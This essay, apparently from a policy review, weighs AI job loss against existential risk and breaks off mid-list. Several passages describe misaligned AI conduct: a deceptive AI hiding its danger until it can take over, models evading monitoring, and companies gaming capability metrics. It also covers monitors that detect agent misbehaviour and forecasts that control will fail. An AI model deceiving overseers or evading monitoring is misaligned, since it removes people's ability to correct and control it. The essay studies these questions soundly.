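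In late 2026 the leading AI companies discussed a trigger that would apply to all of them. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would change over time and that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up.

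Their suggested yardstick, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

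The measure has some advantages as a trigger. It puts old and new models on one scale, and it still works now that many tests have become too easy. It can also show how soon a limit would be reached. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new pace, a limit that had seemed seven years away would be reached in one year.

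Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, four days after Altman and Brockman's essay. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") gives the figures he used. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

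Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat with almost no effort, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Honest companies would have an incentive to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give a model unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of artificial environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another problem that Anthropic raised. Companies waiting at a limit could look for better training methods, and they might then advance even faster when the limit rose.

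Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the closest on his list to an economic indicator, since it measures how productive one small group of workers has become. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says it would be useful for enforcing the limit on the speed of AI self-improvement that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to include in a deal with China.

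In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair as long as the companies set the limits themselves and can raise them when they like. The proposal would mean more if outsiders could check the measurements and decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

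### What the two camps recommended together

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* led to a joint essay by their writers, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought the writers together after a workshop at which several of them tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed.

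Both camps expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Employment figures for those years could therefore do little to settle their dispute about catastrophe. The agreement was already fragile in 2025, because the *AI 2027* authors gave individual median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that could do virtually everything people can. They have since moved their forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027.

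Their recommendations did not depend on who was right about the dates. They agreed that misalignment was still unsolved and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow what the companies were doing.

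Most of these are process rules of the kind Casper and colleagues favour. Both camps also wanted AI to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about its strengths and risks by using it. They feared rapid progress in secret. They asked governments to watch for a hidden "intelligence explosion", even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence.

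The two camps still disagreed about what would protect people from much more capable AI. *AI 2027* forecast that other means of control would fail as systems became increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other means. The two camps agreed on less demanding measures, but these did not quickly become law. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers.

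## Whether job loss is a near-term harm or a path to catastrophe

Putting economic harms first makes most sense if they are separate from existential risk and will arrive earlier. A government could then deal with job losses this decade and existential risk later. But some researchers think mass job loss could itself lead to people losing control of their future. If they are right, a government that waits for serious economic damage before it considers existential risk may start only after the catastrophe has begun.

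### What "near-term" and "long-term" combine

People often call unemployment a near-term problem and loss of control a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI use these labels for four different things:

- Capabilities: whether the problem comes from today's AI or from much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether society feels the effects immediately or far into the future.
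- Certainty: how well people understand the problem.
- Extremity: how large the harm could be.

"Near-term" usually suggests present systems, immediate effects and fairly well-understood harms of any size. "Long-term" suggests advanced systems and severe, lasting harms that are harder to predict. Applying the four dimensions to three cases gives roughly this picture:

| | Biased hiring software | Mass unemployment | Loss of control |
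| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Today's AI | Much broader AI than today's, if the job losses are to last | Probably more capable AI than today's |
| Impacts | Immediate, but possibly lasting | Possibly within years, and either temporary or permanent | Unknown date, permanent at worst |
| Certainty | Well documented | Disputed | Disputed, and largely theoretical |
| Extremity | Serious for the applicants it rejects | Hundreds of millions of livelihoods | Up to the whole of humanity |

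Biased hiring software is mostly a near-term harm and loss of control mostly a long-term one, but unemployment doesn't fit either group. It is a familiar problem that could arrive soon, but AI has never caused mass unemployment, and the scale could be enormous. If Karnofsky is right that AI could automate science before it made most people unemployable, permanent unemployment might come after the dangers that people call long-term.

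The labels also make it easy to rebut a claim an opponent hasn't made. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Similarly, someone who calls unemployment the more urgent problem because it is "near-term" may only mean that we understand it better, which is little evidence that it will arrive first.

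### Why firms and governments serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how job loss could lead to an existential catastrophe. It argues that firms and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to do the work. Kulveit and his co-authors think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need human workers.

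Firms pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want, so firms make money by supplying it. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make things for them. More of the economy could then consist of AI-run businesses supplying one another.

Governments also rely on workers for taxes, on officials to carry out policy, and on soldiers and police to keep them in power. This has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and it limits what they can do, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for its administration, police and army would need its citizens'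 consent much less.

Competition would push firms and governments to hand work and decisions to AI even if nobody wanted the result. A company that has people check every AI decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear one that doesn't. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the replacement more likely. Companies can also spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising to make further automation easier.

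None of this requires an AI to seek power. Each system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost the ability to direct the economy or the state. In the worst version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the same sequence as a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through displaced workers to people who can't meet their basic needs.

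The nearest real examples are "rentier states", whose governments live mostly on income from oil or similar sources rather than on taxes from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty for this reason. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on free health care and public-sector jobs while giving citizens little say in politics. Norway also has a huge oil income and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found oil. These countries partly support the claim that governments listen less to people they don't tax, but they don't show that such governments let people starve. They are also an imperfect test, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and doctors.

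Losing jobs, or even a good deal of influence, would not be enough for an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is existential only if people permanently lose any realistic means of regaining their influence. A country where half the adults had no work would be in terrible trouble, but it could recover if voters could still change the rules.

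### How prosperity could hide the change

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to survive, from relative disempowerment, in which they may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. During the relative kind, output could rise quickly, crime could fall and public services could improve, so anyone watching for economic distress would see very little of it.

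Rising wages could mislead people too. The paper includes a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. This is probably because the tasks only people can do become more valuable as AI makes everything else cheaper, but once few such tasks are left, too many workers compete for them.

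Government accounts could look just as healthy. Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year in taxes on wages and $20 billion from companies. AI then halves the tax from wages and triples the tax from companies, so the total is still $100 billion. But the share that depends on people working has fallen from 80% to 40%, so a general strike would threaten much less of the government's revenue. If the government also pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, they depend on it more than it depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state's goodwill, just as the state has less reason to show it.

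They propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, along with how much money AI spends without supervision and how many major corporate decisions it makes. These figures would be hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer whose AI writes all her code has not necessarily lost any power, and may have gained some. It suggests interviewing people about how they use AI as well as measuring how much they use it. Delegating decisions can also be an improvement. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that research since 1954 has found that statistical prediction is better than human judgement in some fields, and wants society to have those benefits without leaving nobody in charge.

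### Job loss as one strain among several

Job loss could also contribute to a catastrophe without being its main cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual scenario "decisive", meaning that a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. It contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

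In her illustration, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have tried to introduce a universal basic income, but companies have resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. AI propaganda has destroyed trust in the news, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments can't persuade people to cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this scenario, unemployment has already made society poorer and angrier when the blackout comes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose influence because nobody needs their work, which can happen without a shock like the blackout.

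Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the speed with which COVID-19 became a global crisis. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. She also allows for a weaker, much more plausible version of her theory, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity survives.

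In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue more modestly that AI that already exists could be an "existential risk factor." This is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that might not destroy humanity itself but makes something else more likely to do so or makes people less able to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They argue that an AI arms race could make such a war more likely and tempt developers to neglect safety. They also argue that social media algorithms can spread false information and deepen political divisions, which would make a pandemic harder to deal with.

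Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument focuses on power and information, but it extends easily to jobs. If the chance of a catastrophic war this century were 5%, and political anger after mass unemployment raised it by a fifth, it would rise to 6%. That extra percentage point would matter a great deal, though it would not appear in labour statistics. AI's overall effect could still be favourable, since they deliberately leave out most of the ways it might help people prevent disasters.

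### Ownership, votes and revolt

Hanson expects competition to protect people from harmful AI, as it now protects them from bad employers. Kulveit and his co-authors see competition as a large part of the problem. Competition protects a worker because other employers want to hire her, and it would protect her much less if none of them did.

People who lose their jobs to AI might still own shares. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), the most detailed critique of that theory, argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition among huge numbers of copies may keep their pay very low, and governments can tax it. Davidson also doesn't see why competition would force people to give up ownership, since an investor can let an AI manage her money without any supervision and still own the proceeds.

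Davidson accepts that this could leave a small number of people with nearly all the wealth and power. But he doubts that they would lose it too unless their AI were misaligned. The leaders of a few governments and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a way to stop it. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But it is much less reassuring for people who own no shares, and a permanent dictatorship by a few owners could itself be an existential catastrophe.

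One of the paper's authors, apparently Kulveit, replied that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and that later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. On that reading, the example is closer to a violent AI takeover than to a gradual one.

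People would also have votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents legally responsible for what they do, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the gains from automation. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people lose this power because robots become legal persons and come to outnumber human voters. Legislatures could prevent that by refusing to give robots the vote. It would be harder to keep elections from mattering less if ministers relied on AI to draft laws that neither they nor the voters could understand.

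If voting failed, people might revolt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe many ways harms reinforce each other but hardly any ways people push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Countries would also respond differently, and the European Union's stronger protection for workers might reduce the harm there.

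This makes it less likely that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't make the outcome safe. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines even though the government they faced still needed human soldiers. A revolt would have a better chance before AI took over policing than after. It could also lead to civil war or conflict between countries, the kind of risk factor Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

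Hanson makes a broader objection in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, where he considers the worry that society works only because of a fragile combination of habits, values and institutions that AI could help upset. He replies that people have feared the same from immigration, genetic engineering, gay marriage and giving the young too much freedom. In his view, anyone with this worry should try to slow change in general rather than single out AI. He adds that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual and have taken over many roles in the past few centuries without leaving people much worse off.

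That is a good answer to someone who dislikes change but can't say what would go wrong, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors explain what would. Immigrants and rebellious teenagers still work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so a society they change still needs people. The firms and governments in Hanson's example also consist of people. History doesn't show whether firms and governments would treat people as well if they didn't need them, because they have always needed them.

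### Whether a slow danger can wait

If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, economic disruption is an early stage of the danger rather than a separate problem that comes before it. Watching the economy then matters more than it would if jobs were only a rough measure of AI's abilities. But waiting until the disruption is large is also riskier, because people lose bargaining power as they lose work, just as dockers lose the power to win a strike once the port has automated its cranes.

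Davidson, by contrast, would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. He argues that people would have years to study the problem as it developed, much better AI to help them, and a strong motive to solve it. He thinks work on AI takeover and coups is urgent because either might succeed before anyone could respond.

His argument is convincing for research that will be easier once there is something to study, but weaker for measures that depend on people still having influence. *Position* argues that governments should pass its proposed AI tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens, and that reasoning holds even if the tax raises little money at first. Skills may also be hard to recover. Collins's list includes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that operators who leave routine work to machines get too little practice to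 take over in an emergency. A country that wanted to put people back in charge of its power grid after twenty years of automation might find that nobody knew how to run it.

Acting early has drawbacks too. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect such limits to be stopgaps, since firms would try to evade them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. These problems are a reason to begin with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and to choose warning signs that would appear while people still had influence. Labour's share of national income and of tax revenue would be better signs than an unemployment rate of 18%, because both could fall far while most people still had jobs.

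## Whether concern about existential risk crowds out present harms

Some people would put present harms first regardless of which of AI's effects come first. Their "distraction argument" is that talk of extinction uses up limited attention and money that should go to people AI is already hurting. Many of the best-known versions of this argument date from 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

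### Two claims in one argument

In March 2023, an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models cited a paper by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. Four of the paper's authors objected to the letter. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, from Fox Business, reported their complaint that hype "steers the discourse" towards imaginary digital minds. That June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

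Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
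2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes now.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes now.

That conclusion is a causal claim, and it doesn't settle what a government should do. Someone who thought extinction mattered far more could accept it and still consider the distraction worthwhile. Anyone who recommends putting present harms first also has to argue that these harms matter more, are more certain or are easier to reduce.

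The priority claim doesn't depend on the claim that talk of extinction has set back work on more urgent harms. Brookings makes only the priority claim in its July 2025 commentary, which repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that fearing extinction from AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Gebru and *Nature* make both claims.

### Whether the talk has these effects

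For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the alarm and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers. AI companies also react quickly to embarrassing failures. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in early 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same year that he vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk.

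These are good answers to *Nature*'s suggestion that the alarm serves the industry, but they are weaker against the simpler point that a parliamentary committee can hear only a limited number of witnesses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Their example of Newsom's veto is also out of date. California passed SB 53 a year later, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish how they will test for and limit catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of control. Politicians now write some laws with future AI in mind, so it matters whether this has hindered laws on other harms.

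### What alarming headlines do to people's concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes individuals less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

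Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table compares people who read about existential risk with those who read nothing.

| Rating | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
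| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the bottom three rows would be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in May, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Calculated from the published figures, the margin of error in June runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. Only the two increases in the top row and the 0.18-point rise in February pass the threshold, which suggests that reading about extinction may even have made people slightly more worried about present harms.

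In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* sums this up as people fearing more for their jobs than for their survival.

The experiments measure what individuals believe after reading a few headlines. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so any lasting distraction could already have affected everybody. Participants can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a ministry that hires a biosecurity expert may have no money left for someone who understands hiring software. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism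 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats it as evidence about individuals, which leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

### Research, grants and laws

Conference papers provide the most detailed evidence on institutions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 34 papers to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Silva describes this as safety overshadowing ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 4.2% of papers at the mainstream technical conferences in 2025 were about ethics.

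But ethics also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety's extra share therefore came from the rest of machine learning. Ethics research also became less concentrated in its own conferences, which published 40% of its papers in the first three years and 32% in the last three. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable, but the counts can't show that. They are also a poor measure of concern about extinction, because only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the others were about topics such as how models work inside and how to make them follow instructions.

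Silva's better evidence of neglect comes from the companies' own safety frameworks. Most have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Under most frameworks, then, a model can be biased without crossing any threshold that requires the company to act. This is a real gap, but companies might not have written thresholds for discrimination even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

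Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations after the alarm about existential risk in spring 2023, and to steady or rising Google searches about present harms. In August that year, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose. After adjusting for overall interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright, slightly more about the League and little change for most other topics. This is weak evidence about the longer term, because many other things affect what people search for and foundations often plan grants months ahead.

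Larger sums followed when MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year programme by ten American foundations, covering subjects including work, democracy and education. So far its pooled fund has distributed money more slowly than the headline suggests. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million for the first recipients and $10 million for a later open call. Talk of extinction may have reduced the foundations' giving by competing for their attention, or increased it by making AI seem important.

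Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that governments were distracted. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. They contrast this range with the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which they say concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and automation. The review doesn't measure what governments did before and after, and an international agenda can be lopsided without any country doing less at home.

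Governments have kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued within days of the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. *AI Watermarking* (2026) examines 43 bills and laws meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, including 32 from 18 American states. Only seven had become law.

Existential risk is also not the only topic that competes with present harms for politicians' attention. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, found that states discussed AI's risks in far less depth than its benefits. If politicians stop talking about extinction, they may talk about growth and better public services rather than about people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly.

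Overall, the evidence counts against the claim that concern about extinction has caused a general neglect of present harms. It doesn't rule out that this concern has displaced some attention to present harms in particular places, such as a summit agenda or a company's list of thresholds.

### Present harm as an argument against future danger

The priority claim is harder to test with data. In a 2021 *Washington Post* article, Daron Acemoglu argued that people should fear AI for what it is now, citing harms such as surveillance and lost jobs, and stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence". He has since become more worried about AI and jobs.

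Replying to Acemoglu in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Scott Alexander argued that AI's present harms are no reason to dismiss warnings about later ones, just as hurricanes and wildfires already caused by climate change would be no reason to dismiss warnings of famine in 2100. He complained that Acemoglu's article contained no argument about superintelligence. He also thinks the dangers differ in kind, because older technologies, including electricity, helped people do harm more efficiently, whereas a superintelligent AI would be a new actor whose ethics people only partly controlled.

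Alexander is right about the logic, but his reply applies only to someone who offers present harm as evidence that future AI will be safe. Acemoglu could have meant that people have limited time and should spend it on problems they can already see. Alexander's hurricane example doesn't refute that claim about priorities.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, comes closer to answering it. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He objects that *Nature* dismissed the warnings of leading AI researchers without comparable expertise on its own side. Wrongly dismissing a real danger of extinction would be far worse than investigating a false one, so he puts a much heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

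Price uses commercial aviation as a rough guide to the acceptable risk from AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, and he thinks the risk from AI should be no higher. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise put the risk at 0.12%, or about one in 800. A risk per flight and a risk over a century aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is so large that, by Price's standard, even the sceptics' estimate justifies serious assessment.

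One objection to Price's rule is that it could forbid almost anything. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, which would kill seven people. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same with eight billion lives at stake would require a risk of about one in 100 trillion, which nobody could demonstrate. Price replies that the claimed risks from AI are far from tiny, so the problem doesn't arise here. That is enough to show that experts should examine the danger, but his rule doesn't settle how much a government should spend on it compared with its other problems.

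### Scarce money, experts and parliamentary time

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, make the best case for putting present harms first. They accept that AI might one day wipe out humanity, but argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. People can reduce present harms without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance, and the institutions they build will help with later dangers. The authors also doubt that anyone would trust us to handle future harms if we won't do the hard work on present ones. They assumed that most people who signed the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off. That assumption was more plausible in 2023 than it is now.

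What people can do now remains important, because spending the next million pounds on a larger problem doesn't always do more good. Suppose a foundation could pay for audits of welfare software that would prevent 5,000 wrongful refusals a year. For the same money, it could fund research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives on average. By that estimate, the research looks much better. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, it would save only eight lives on average, and nobody may ever find out which figure was right. The auditors would know within a year or two whether refusals had fallen, and could use what they learned to improve the next audit.

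This is a strong reason to fund the audits, but some work on catastrophic risk also gives quick feedback. Researchers can build a monitor for today's AI agents, let the agents misbehave in a test and count how often the monitor detects it. Brookings expects research on the faults of current models to provide clues about more distant dangers. Alexander similarly argues that transparency research could help people understand how an algorithm makes parole decisions and, later, whether an advanced AI is hiding its goals.

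When research effort is scarce, that can also be a reason to direct it to neglected problems. If only 28 papers at the leading conferences over six years were mainly about the core catastrophic risks, an extra researcher might achieve more on those risks than in a crowded field. But companies and research groups publish much of this work elsewhere, so this count understates the field's size.

How much the two causes compete depends on which resource is scarce. Specialists can't easily switch fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own fields. Somebody who studies the inner workings of language models probably wouldn't be auditing welfare software otherwise. Money and students who haven't chosen a subject are easier to move.

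Parliamentary time is probably the hardest to share. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents, or protecting employees who speak out, can serve both causes. But a bill on redundancy pay does nothing about an uncontrollable model, so a minister with room for only one bill has to choose. Expert opinion would not settle the choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of AI risk concerned them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists. Concentration of power and disinformation came next.

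### Where unemployment belongs

Unemployment is hard to assign to one side of this debate because both cite it. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a researcher at Gebru's institute, lists it among the real harms. They describe employers who lay people off from stable jobs and then rehire them on lower pay to correct a machine's output, and contractors who do traumatic, badly paid work labelling data. Hoes and Gilardi also count job losses among the immediate harms, but Kulveit and his co-authors treat the loss of work as a possible route to existential catastrophe.

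The two sides are mostly talking about different harms. Hanna and Bender's examples concern companies' current mistreatment of workers, which a labour inspector could investigate this week. Mass unemployment from AI is still a forecast. Alexander noticed this problem in Acemoglu's article, which called AI's effect on employment its "most ominous" present effect. The research Acemoglu cited, some of it his own, found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but it detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The later shortfall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations is stronger evidence, though economists still dispute how much of it AI caused.

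Anyone who sets extinction aside because it is speculative should be careful about putting mass unemployment in its place, since that is also a forecast. The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms can support better pay for data labellers or help for people who have already lost their jobs. It gives much less support to making a forecast of 15% unemployment the first concern of AI policy, because critics could say that this too distracts from wrongful arrests and biased hiring. The case for preparing early has to rest on how likely mass unemployment is, how much harm it would do and what governments can usefully do beforehand. People who fear extinction ask for their forecast to be judged the same way.

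## Putting jobs first as a political strategy

Some people who think extinction is the greatest danger from AI would still campaign on jobs. They expect voters who ignore warnings about extinction to fight for their livelihoods, and they hope this pressure will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The strategy depends on how voters and legislatures behave, so it could work even if economic data provide no evidence about extinction risk.

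### Unrest as a route to a ban

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose the most drastic version of this strategy. They start from an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who think humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research. The three philosophers worry that safety work makes a ban less likely, because it prevents the accidents that would frighten people into supporting one. They suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for the ban.

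Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work. If an accident killed a few people, companies could call it a glitch and promise to fix it, while a much larger accident might come too late. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents at all until it was powerful enough to take over. Mass job losses would be harder to explain away, so Sterri and Skjelbred would use those instead. Their plan has roughly four steps:

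1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find other jobs, and some don't retrain because they expect AI to take the next job too.
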